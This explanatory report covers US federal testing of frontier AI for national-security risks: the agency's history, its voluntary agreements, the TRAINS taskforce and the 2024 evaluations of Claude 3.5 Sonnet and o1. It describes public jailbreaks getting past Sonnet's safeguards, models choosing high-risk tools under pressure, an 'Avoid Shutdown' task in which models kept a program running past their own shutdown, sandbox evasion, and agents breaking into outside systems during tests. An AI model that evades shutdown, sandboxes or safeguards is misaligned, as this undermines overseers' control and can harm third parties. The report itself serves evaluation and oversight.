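# National security testing as the surviving US channel for evaluating frontier AI risk

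## Government testing of frontier AI and the claim that security keeps it alive

Since 2024 the United States government has tested frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, to find out whether they could help someone break into computer networks or build a weapon. It has sometimes tested models before their public release. A small unit of the Commerce Department runs the tests under voluntary agreements with developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. President Joe Biden's administration created the unit in 2023 as part of a broad AI safety policy. President Donald Trump cancelled much of that policy after he returned to office in January 2025, but the testing continued.

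A common explanation for why the government still tests frontier AI is that the testing counts as national security work, which both parties want the government to do. Critics answer that, because of this label, the government now measures fewer dangers or keeps the results from the public. The dispute is about measuring catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that people misusing AI, or AI systems acting outside human control, will cause mass casualties or comparable damage.

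### What government testers do

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or tends to do, under conditions the testers set. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods of evaluating weapons and cyber risks. Automated assessments run many tasks with little human supervision, so other testers can repeat them, but they don't capture the back-and-forth of a real misuse attempt well. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the adversary and try to get dangerous help from the model. Human uplift trials measure how well people perform when working with the model, and companies and officials increasingly cite these trials in decisions about whether to release a model.

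Developers use these methods too, and publish summaries of their findings in system cards. A developer has the fullest access to its own model but an obvious interest in a reassuring result. Government testers have no product to sell, but they see only what the developer gives them. They can bring in weapons specialists whose knowledge is partly secret. They can also write questions that were not in any model's training data. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI said one reason for governments to have their own tests is that models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. A high score on a public test may therefore reflect familiarity with the questions.

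*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 Associated Press report, compared AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The AI testing center depends on AI companies for access and sets no binding standards.

Accounts of this work distinguish a model's *capability*, what it can do when asked, from its *propensity*, what it tends to do unasked. A model has the capability to break into a server if it can write the code to do so, and it shows the propensity if it breaks into one during an unrelated task because that is the quickest way to finish. A model can have the propensity for an action without the capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models simulated dangerous tools and put them under pressure, for instance by making resources scarce. The models frequently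 chose the high-risk tools, although they could not have carried out such actions unaided, so a test of capability alone would have rated them as harmless.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, describes both measurements as necessary but immature. It cites a model that gave bomb-making instructions whenever the request came in Morse code, a flaw researchers found only after its release. According to the agenda, current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. A clean result therefore means only that testers did not find the capability.

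Test results depend heavily on *elicitation*, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. A model that fails to exploit a software flaw in a single reply may succeed once testers give it a command line and fifty attempts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' written safety policies, quotes one developer's list of techniques: prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and the use of software tools. The review gave half marks for elicitation because the policy offered no evidence that the developer's effort would match a real attacker's.

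A developer's safeguards can also hide a model's knowledge from testers. If a model refuses every question about nerve agents, testers learn that the refusals work but not what the model could reveal without them. They can find out with a *reduced-safeguard model*, a version whose refusals or filters the developer has removed or weakened. NIST, the Commerce Department institute that houses the testing center, reported in May 2026 that developers frequently supply such versions and that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

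*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with a model than with ordinary sources such as web search. If novices with a model can plan a dangerous synthesis and equally able novices with a search engine cannot, the gap between them is the uplift. Measuring it is expensive because it takes two groups of people, so testers often use cheaper tests. DualChem, which Scale AI built with the testing center and released in October 2026, measures how accurately models answer 600 chemistry questions that have both benign and harmful uses. FedScoop reported that about 30 frontier models averaged roughly 50 percent, that the best reached about 67 percent, and that models mostly answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. These scores don't measure how much a novice gains from the answers, and the method for measuring that is still unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices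 for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance in November ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's current term for AI).

### A reporting duty, and no duty to submit models

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and the Federal Register published, set the terms of federal AI policy. It names eight principles, including security, workers' interests, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy, but its treatment of the most capable systems is mostly about security. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly trained model that performs, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological,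 radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception.

Companies building such models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output) and the results of their red-team tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, this duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) described as a 73-year-old national security law. So the government was already relying on security powers to oversee AI developers at the height of Biden's safety agenda,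 well before anyone needed a framing that would appeal to Trump.

The duty had a large gap. Companies had to report their own results, but the reporting clause did not require them to give the government a model to test. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, a company had to report the results of "any" red-team tests it had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to affect real or virtual events, and self-replication. If it had not run any such tests, it had no results to report.

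A few days later, at the British AI safety summit in November 2023, the administration announced the government's own testing body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). According to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*, it was placed inside NIST with an initial budget of $10 million and no regulatory power, and Elizabeth Kelly was appointed director in February 2024. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. Its successor, Executive Order 14409, which he signed in 2026, is voluntary and does not require licensing. Congress has not passed legislation to fill the gap. In July 2026 the AI policy publication Transformer noted in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that no law sets out CAISI's responsibilities and that neither officials nor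 companies have a legal duty to listen to it. The government has tested models before release only when companies agreed.

Four bodies do most of the work:

- NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, develops measurement methods, guidelines and voluntary standards.
- The NSA, the National Security Agency, is part of the Defense Department; it intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.
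- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps civilian agencies and the operators of power grids, pipelines and similar systems to keep hackers out.
- The Energy Department's national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons, supply scientific expertise and computing power.

The testing center was called AISI until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* dates the announcement to 3 June. In September 2026, Trump decided to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", as the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* describes. The center then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name in use by 12 October, when CNA's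 *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* appeared. "Super intelligence" refers to the same commercial AI systems as the old term and does not imply superhuman ability.

### The argument from security

The argument is that a new administration can abandon "AI safety" as a policy and still keep the testing, because the testing is part of national defense. Republicans and Democrats disagree about whether the government should regulate AI, but they agree that it must defend the country against attack. On this view, that defense includes finding out whether a model can help a terrorist culture a pathogen or help a foreign intelligence service shut down a power grid.

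Officials had already linked AI testing to national security under Biden. In November 2024, the Commerce Department's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of agencies chaired by the institute. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, called safe AI innovation "a public safety and national security imperative", and the release tied the group to Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, issued the month before. After the institute was renamed in 2025, MacKenzie said in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a release from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that its "core mission" continued because lawmakers, industry groups and the public supported it across party lines.

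The documents partly support the claim. Axios, in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), reported a draft announcement that kept the word "safety" in the institute's name and left its responsibilities largely the same. The final version, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, dropped that word but kept the voluntary agreements and the evaluations of capabilities "that may pose risks to national security". The second renaming changed even less. The mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats Lutnick's six tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

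Still, a security mission does not always protect an agency from cuts. About 1,000 people, nearly a third of the staff, left CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, in the first months of Trump's second term, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. Trump officials defended shrinking the agency by citing alleged censorship in its work on misinformation. By November 2026 the White House was hiring hundreds of people to rebuild it. The security label seems to have helped in the end, but it did not protect CISA while officials associated the agency with a cause they disliked. Lutnick expressed the same suspicion in his statement on the testing center. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", then promised to hold AI systems to national security standards.

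Industry support is a competing explanation for the program's survival, and it is hard to separate from the security one. MacKenzie's release lists industry groups among the institute's backers, and the Associated Press reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the center more money and support. Developers may value a single federal office that tests their models, imposes no requirements and gives them technical feedback. If that kept the program alive, the security language may have served mainly to make a convenient arrangement look respectable.

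### Two objections: narrowing and secrecy

Amos Toh, a senior counsel at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was framing model safety as a security matter that requires executive discretion and secrecy. He said this framing overshadows AI's risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

The complaint about narrowing covers two losses. The first is the set of harms Toh cites, which Executive Order 14110 addressed and the testing center's current mission leaves out. These harms are serious, but a program could drop all of them and still measure catastrophic risk well. The second loss, within the security category itself, would matter more for catastrophic risk. The 2023 definition of a dangerous model included evasion of human control. Under the 2025 mission, which the 2026 version repeats, the center is supposed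 to focus on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The mission doesn't mention loss of control or nuclear weapons, but it introduces its examples with "such as", which leaves room for both, so the text alone cannot show that the center stopped looking for them.

Joint advice published by NIST, the NSA and CISA in mid-October 2026 is also evidence against narrowing. It covers incidents in which AI agents take unauthorized actions during training or testing. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar column by an executive of the security company Mitiga, reasonably criticizes the document for neglecting the outside organizations that such agents break into. The more relevant limit for the narrowing thesis is that the document advises companies on how to prepare and respond but does not measure how likely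 a given model is to cause such an incident.

The critics have a stronger case on secrecy. Transformer reported that the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, and the Associated Press found in November that the center had stopped making its research public. Some work still came out. NIST's page for the center lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June 2026, and the draft guidance on uplift was released in November. The center's mission refers to "unclassified evaluations" and does not require it to withhold results. But unclassified results can still go unpublished, and Toh objects to that. He said decisions of such consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

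### Five questions for judging survival

An office can keep its staff and agreements but lose most of its usefulness, so whether the testing survived depends on what counts as survival. Five questions distinguish the possible outcomes.

Government testers have adequate access if they receive the newest models from all the leading American developers, before release and with reduced safeguards, early enough to act on what they find. They largely lack it if they get only the public version, or get the model a day or two before launch. Because access is voluntary, a developer could also withdraw it after an unwelcome result.

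To count as evaluating catastrophic risk, government tests need to cover cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear misuse, and also loss of control. They need to measure what models tend to do as well as what they can do. Tests limited to dangers associated with foreign attackers would not be enough, however good they are.

The Associated Press put the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). With enough money, the center could test each major release thoroughly and work hard to draw out the model's full capabilities. With too few people, testers run only quick automated tests, miss what a determined attacker would find, and might report that a model is less capable than it is.

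The center should publish its results in enough detail for an outsider to learn which model it tested, on what tasks, with how much elicitation, and how the model scored. Some secrecy is reasonable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share, and a list of prompts that produce a working weapon recipe would be hazardous to publish. A summary that omits such details meets this standard, but guidance on how to test, with no findings from actual tests, does not.

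*Do the results affect decisions?* The clearest evidence that they do is a developer fixing a flaw or delaying a release because of what government testers found, or an official citing their findings when restricting a model. If testers brief their superiors but the decision comes out of a contest among other advisers, the answer is no. Transformer described the disputes over model releases in the summer of 2026 in roughly this way. Influence on decisions is the hardest of the five to observe because a developer may quietly fix a weakness after private feedback. If the center publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the company did so or ignored the warning.

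## The 2024 agreements and the first joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

### What OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to

In August 2024 AISI gained, by agreement, a way for the government to test the newest models itself, which Executive Order 14110 had not provided. On 29 August it announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. They would also work with the institute to study how to measure models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. AISI planned to collaborate with UK AISI (then the UK AI Safety Institute) on suggesting safety improvements to both companies.

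The companies had already made promises to the government. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that 16 companies had accepted the Biden administration's voluntary commitments on AI safety. The new agreements went further because they let officials examine the models. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported that the announcement came amid a growing push to regulate catastrophic AI risks, including a controversial bill in California. The prospect of a binding state law may have made voluntary federal testing more attractive to developers, although NIST did not give this as a reason.

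NIST's announcement summarized the memoranda but left out how many days before a launch the testers would get a model, whether the developer would remove any safeguards first, whether a company could hold back results it disliked, and what would happen if the testers found something alarming. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. If so, either company could have withheld a model or ended the arrangement without breaking the law, and AISI could have declined to test. Either way, the institute had no power to delay a release. The testing center renegotiated the agreements in 2026.

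The first two sets of published results include some details missing from the announcement. The testers had access to both models before release, for what they called a limited period. They gave each developer their initial findings before launch but published their results only afterward. Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their joint report on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published their results on 18 December. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentioned the two governments' tests but did not include the findings, so customers did not have them on launch day.

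### How the testers ran an evaluation

Both institutes signed the two technical reports as "US AISI" and "UK AISI". They ran separate tests and compared their methods and interpretations. In the first report, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described a procedure that most later evaluations of this kind resemble.

Staff began with a "development set", a group of practice tasks that did not count toward the score. They ran the model on these and read the logs by hand for problems unrelated to its ability, such as a confusing prompt or a broken tool. They fixed these problems before running the full set of scored tasks. Keeping the sets separate matters because adjusting prompts on the scored tasks artificially raises the score. The separation was not perfect, since staff still corrected a small number of bugs in the scored tasks. With o1, enough problems remained after the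 first full run that they went back to the practice tasks, made more repairs and ran everything again.

In some tests the model only answered questions. In others it worked as an *agent*, taking a series of actions on a computer through the testers' software. The software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its previous actions and their results. The model replied with a proposed action, which the software carried out inside an isolated virtual machine, adding the output to the record. This cycle repeated until the model solved the task or reached its step limit. Depending on the task, the tools included a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and Ghidra, a program for reverse-engineering compiled software.

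The model had several attempts at many of the tasks. The institutes reported the results as *Pass@N*, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in N attempts. Pass@10 fits the case of an attacker who can check whether an attempt worked and try again. Pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, is the better guide when a failed attempt would alert the victim.

The testers also ran older models on the same tasks to show what the new model added to what was already available. For Sonnet, these reference models were the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. The upgraded Sonnet was then one of the reference models for o1. In the Sonnet tests, the institutes tuned their agents mainly to the two Claude models to avoid missing a dangerous jump in the new one, so small gaps between the Claude and OpenAI models may have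 come from the tuning.

### What they tested and found

The Sonnet evaluation covered biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The o1 evaluation covered all of these except safeguards.

To test cyber skills, both institutes used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player must break into a system to find a hidden string of text. US AISI used all 40 challenges in Cybench, a public collection from four professional-level competitions. Each model got ten attempts at each challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt, and each command had to finish within 180 seconds. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 15 of them public and 32 written privately, which experts had graded by the skill they required. The levels included "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little security knowledge, and "cybersecurity apprentice", someone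 with one to three years of professional experience.

To test how well the models could do AI development, AISI gave them nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public set in which an agent must improve a machine-learning program, such as one that identifies marine wildlife in undersea photographs. A score of 0 percent meant no improvement over a simple starting solution, and 100 percent meant matching the best human result. UK AISI used its own suite of software and reasoning tasks, over half of them adapted from METR, a research organization that tests AI agents.

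Each "best reference" column in the table gives the highest score among the older models in that round of testing. The cyber scores are Pass@10.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference (November) | o1 | Best reference (December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Cybench | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI, non-expert cyber tasks | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK AISI, apprentice cyber tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
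| AISI, MLAgentBench | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI, software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI, general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

o1 has two entries because the second technical report is inconsistent. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) put its apprentice score at 46 percent in the summary and 36 percent in the detailed results. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the short public version, used 36 percent.

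UK AISI also had a person work alongside the upgraded Sonnet on three challenges to see how much help it needed on tasks it had failed alone. In one challenge with three software flaws, the model regularly found two, but it could not exploit the third, a cryptographic flaw, even with extra hints. In another, it failed to write a working exploit even after the tester gave it the correct strategy and part of the code. These sessions were more informative about the model's limits than the percentages, because they showed that it often had a correct plan and could not carry it out. If it had lacked only the right idea, it could have been dangerous in the hands of someone who had that idea.

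In biology, AISI used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical research skills such as reading DNA sequences, planning molecular cloning and troubleshooting laboratory protocols. It compared the scores with those of PhD-level biologists who had already taken the test. The upgraded Sonnet was clearly weaker than the experts on cloning, protocols and scientific figures, about equal on data tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools for handling them. AISI did not test either model's knowledge of biological weapons. UK AISI also ran biology tests but withheld the results from both reports.

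The safeguard tests measured how well *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, worked on the upgraded Sonnet. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported that publicly available jailbreaks defeated the built-in safeguards in most cases, and that UK AISI could also get around them routinely. Both institutes described this as consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. To grade thousands of harmful answers, AISI used a non-public "helpful-only" version of Sonnet, because an ordinary model might have refused to read them. So AISI already had a reduced-safeguard model from Anthropic in 2024, though it used the model for grading.

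OpenAI gave the testers an early version of o1 that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. It also had trouble using tools and often formatted its output wrongly. The testers changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better suited to tool use might score higher. On one UK AISI task, which requires the model to notice when its tools are faulty, o1 succeeded in 24 percent of attempts and the older o1-preview in 73 percent. This gap seems to support the warning, because the newer model probably did not reason that much worse.

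One group of tasks in the o1 report is relevant to loss of control. In "Avoid Shutdown", the agent must ensure that a program writes a particular value to a file after the agent itself has been shut down, while an adversary tries to prevent this. o1 succeeded in 11 percent of single attempts and solved 57 percent of the variants at least once in ten attempts. The upgraded Sonnet's figures were 21 and 71 percent. The testers told the models to do this, so the results measure the models' ability to do it, not their tendency to do it uninstructed.

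All these scores are now out of date. In both reports, no model solved any of the 16 Cybench challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. By October 2026, AI agents had broken into the systems of outside organizations while being tested. An official would learn very little about a model that can do that from a test made up mostly of beginner and apprentice exercises.

### A worked example: 13 challenges against 14

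The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 Cybench challenges (32.5 percent) and the best reference model solved 14 (35 percent), so the 2.5-point gap between them amounts to one challenge.

Suppose the 40 challenges are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. The model's true success rate is the share it would solve if it attempted the whole pool, and the score from 40 challenges is an estimate of that share. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* tasks, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For Sonnet:

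√(0.325 × 0.675 / 40) ≈ 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points.

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 14.5 points, on either side of Sonnet's score, from about 18 to 47 percent. The same calculation for the reference model gives 20 to 50 percent. The Wilson formula, which works better for small samples, gives a similar range for Sonnet, 20 to 48 percent. With 40 challenges, the test cannot distinguish a model that would solve a fifth of such problems from one that would solve nearly half, so a gap of 2.5 points is too small to be meaningful. US AISI and UK AISI also called the difference smaller than measurement error.

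Comparing the two intervals, however, ignores the fact that both models attempted the same 40 challenges, so the useful evidence is in the challenges that only one model solved. The per-challenge results imply that there was exactly one, which the reference model solved in one of ten attempts and Sonnet failed in all ten. A single disagreement is too little evidence to show which model is better. When the testers ran the upgraded Sonnet on the same 40 challenges again for the o1 report, it solved 14, a change as large as the original gap between the two models.

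OpenAI's o1 solved 18 challenges, compared with 14 for the best reference model. Its interval of about 30 to 60 percent overlaps heavily with the reference model's 20 to 50 percent, which by itself would suggest that the gap could be luck. But o1 solved every challenge that any reference model solved, so it differed from the best one on only four challenges and solved all four. If the two models were equally good, each would be equally likely to solve any challenge on which they differed. The chance of o1 solving all four would then be (1/2)⁴, about 6 percent, and the chance of either model solving all four would be 12.5 percent. Researchers usually want less than 5 percent before they call a difference significant, so the evidence suggests that o1 is better but isn't conclusive.

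US AISI and UK AISI reported that o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved. It solved one in all ten attempts, another in three and the third in one. I would put most weight on the first result, which is hard to explain as luck.

The error bars in both reports show one standard error on either side, which covers the true value only about two-thirds of the time. A 95 percent interval would be about twice as wide. The bars also leave out uncertainty from the testers' own choices. On MLAgentBench, the upgraded Sonnet scored 57 percent in November, with five attempts per task and up to 60 messages each. In December, with ten attempts and up to 100 messages, it averaged 49 percent. The eight-point drop is almost as large as Sonnet's nine-point lead over the best reference model in November.

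### From a score to a judgement of risk

The numbers alarmed some readers. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a commentary from an advocacy group, took the Sonnet results in biology and on safeguards as evidence of "significant shortcomings" in the state of AI safety. The safeguard half of this reading is fair, since the jailbreaks did work. The biology half asks more of the scores than they can give. Sonnet beat the experts on multiple-choice questions about DNA and protein sequences, and a multiple-choice test lets a model reach the right answer by ruling out the wrong ones. AISI checked this in the o1 evaluation. It rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the models had to produce the answer themselves, and scores generally fell. (Some of o1's wrong answers were nearly right, such as 380 where the key had 379.)

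A score can be too high if the model saw the questions in training, and every benchmark that AISI used in the two reports was public. UK AISI had written most of its cyber challenges privately for this reason. In the Sonnet evaluation, the models did slightly worse on the private challenges than on the public ones, as one would expect if they had memorized some of the public ones. UK AISI judged the difference too small to change its broad conclusions, but warned that there were few tasks and that the two sets differed in other ways. That judgment is reasonable for UK AISI's tests, but it doesn't support AISI's results, because AISI had no private tasks to compare.

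A score can also understate what a model can do, and for catastrophic risk this is the more worrying error. The testers had limited time, tried one basic agent design and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. A determined attacker faces none of these limits, so a measured score should be read as a lower bound. In the biology tests, for example, o1 with tools scored below human experts on the cloning questions when it answered each question once, but matched them when AISI asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer.

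The institutes partly answered this for cyber tasks. Cutting Sonnet's allowance on Cybench from 100 messages to 50 lowered its success rate by less than one percent, which suggested that a larger allowance would not have helped much. The argument was weaker for o1, which kept solving challenges at message counts where the other models had levelled off. UK AISI acknowledged that it could not estimate the ceiling of o1's cyber abilities. Its later research supports the worry. In a summary of *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI reported that raising limits on computing power changes both the measured capability of AI agents and how fast the frontier appears to move.

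A score of 45 percent on a set of hacking puzzles is hard to interpret without knowing who else can solve them. For Cybench, the only human comparison was the time the first competing team took to solve each challenge, which the institutes called a rough proxy. The teams differed in size, and their members were competitors rather than the novices whose abilities a model might raise. Neither report includes an uplift study, but both institutes listed such studies as future work. They also wanted to monitor how people misuse models after release, because a controlled test cannot show which abilities criminals will find useful.

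AISI had help with part of this problem in the o1 evaluation. Cyber specialists from the NSA and CISA read records of the models' attempts and assessed how realistic the challenges were and what the models' strengths would mean for real attacks. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security assisted with biology. Such expert judgement would turn scores on the challenges into an estimate of danger, but the published report describes the cyber review without giving its conclusions. UK AISI's biology results were also unpublished, so the public already lacked some of the most security-relevant findings in 2024, under an administration that spoke openly of AI safety.

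The institutes declined to draw a conclusion about risk, and both reports carry a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe or appropriate for release. That was honest, since 40 puzzles and a multiple-choice biology test could establish little. It also left the decision about release entirely to the developers, and neither report records whether Anthropic or OpenAI changed anything after seeing the findings.

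## The TRAINS taskforce and how agencies share the work

The specialists who helped AISI evaluate o1 came from the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Homeland Security. All four belonged to the TRAINS taskforce, a standing group chaired by AISI. AISI announced the taskforce on 20 November 2024, the day after it published the Claude 3.5 Sonnet results. The Defense Department took part with the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the military's use of AI. Homeland Security took part with CISA, and the health department with NIH. The Energy Department brought ten national laboratories. According to the Commerce Department's announcement, they included Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which design nuclear weapons.

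According to the Commerce Department, the members would develop new tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. They would cover nuclear and radiological hazards, chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure protection and conventional military capabilities, and the department left the list open for additions. It did not explain the military item, but probably meant how far a model could help a foreign army with ordinary weapons, since it also mentioned stopping adversaries from misusing American technology in the announcement.

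AI acting outside human control was not on the list, although President Biden had told AISI a month earlier to assess what models could do autonomously. So the omission predates the Trump administration, whose 2025 mission for the center also leaves out loss of control. Nearly two years later, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds were urging agencies to test models more rigorously, including for "sandbox evasion". This means attempts by an AI system to get around the isolated environment used to test it.

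The plan for sharing the work predated the presidential election, which Trump won two weeks before the announcement. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* noted doubts about AISI's future because Trump intended to repeal the executive order behind it, and MeriTalk reported that Congress was trying to write the institute into law. This uncertainty gave AISI good reason to seek allies in the NSA and the weapons laboratories.

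### Who was to test what

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), known as NSM-25, set out that plan on 24 October 2024. It made AISI the government's main contact for AI developers and gave it the unclassified testing of models before release. Other agencies were to run classified tests in their own fields. The table shows the memorandum's main testing duties. Its February and April dates come from *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*, a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, and the later dates are counted from the day Biden signed the memorandum.

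| Hazard | Agency | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological, chemical and autonomy risks, unclassified | AISI | Seek to test at least two frontier models before release | 22 April 2025 |
| Cyber, classified | NSA | Develop rapid tests of models' ability to aid attacks | 21 February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy | Seek to develop rapid tests, then complete a first evaluation | 21 February and 22 April 2025 |
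| Chemical and biological, classified | Energy, Homeland Security and AISI | Write a roadmap for future tests | 22 May 2025 |
| Chemical and biological, classified | Energy | Set up a pilot project with facilities for tests | 21 July 2025 |

The Energy Department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* described the department's task as leading the government's safety tests of frontier models for nuclear risks through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the nuclear arsenal.

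The NSA had four months to develop classified cyber tests, but on chemical and biological weapons Biden asked only for a roadmap and a pilot project. One reason may be diplomatic, since a government that writes detailed tasks about making nerve agents can look, from abroad, as if it were making them. The roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody would misconstrue the evaluations as "offensive capability development". It was to go to the president's national security adviser, so outsiders might not know whether the agencies ever wrote it.

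Biden also required any agency that tested AI systems for safety to give AISI its results within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified material. AISI had to report to the president at least once a year on its findings, whether developers' fixes had worked, and whether the test methods were good enough. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, AISI would pass the finding and any advice to the developer.

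Although Biden's memorandum was a national security document, it also directed AISI to consider risks to privacy and civil rights, including discrimination, "as appropriate". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center says the Trump administration's security framing overshadows these harms. The memorandum shows that a government can use that framing and still consider them.

All of the testing deadlines fell after Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025. AISI had published two evaluations by then, but only the one of o1 could count toward its target of two models, because Anthropic had released the upgraded Sonnet two days before Biden signed the memorandum.

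### Why one agency cannot do it alone

Testing an AI model for weapons risks depends on several organizations. The company owns the model and can refuse access. The Energy Department, the NSA and Homeland Security hold the classified information about weapons and attackers needed to judge whether the model's answers are dangerous. NIST has the measurement experts, and CISA's *AI Red Teaming* credits it with developing the broader testing methods that include red-teaming.

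The skills do not overlap much. A weapons chemist can tell whether a model's answer would work but may not know how many questions it takes to show that a model is better than another rather than lucky. A measurement scientist knows that the difference between 13 and 14 solved challenges means nothing, but can't judge a chemical synthesis. The companies also have a reason to prefer one office over several, because a developer that dealt separately with the NSA, a nuclear laboratory and the health department would have to negotiate access and confidentiality with each.

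In a rare account of how a member takes part, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) named its two representatives, Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led the lab's investment in generative AI. Baweja said the taskforce gave AI safety experts a chance to evaluate models before deployment. Neither job title suggests weapons expertise, so the two presumably connect the taskforce with colleagues who have it.

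### A hypothetical chemical-weapons evaluation

In a hypothetical evaluation, a developer plans to release a model in six weeks and, under its voluntary agreement, gives the testing center a reduced-safeguard version. The model runs on the company's servers, where employees could read whatever the testers type, so the testers can't use classified questions. They could write unclassified substitutes or ask the company to install the model on a classified government network. The second option would require the company to trust the government with the model's weights, its most valuable secret. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that the center had begun working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential, which might eventually ease this conflict. In this example, the company agrees to use the classified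 network.

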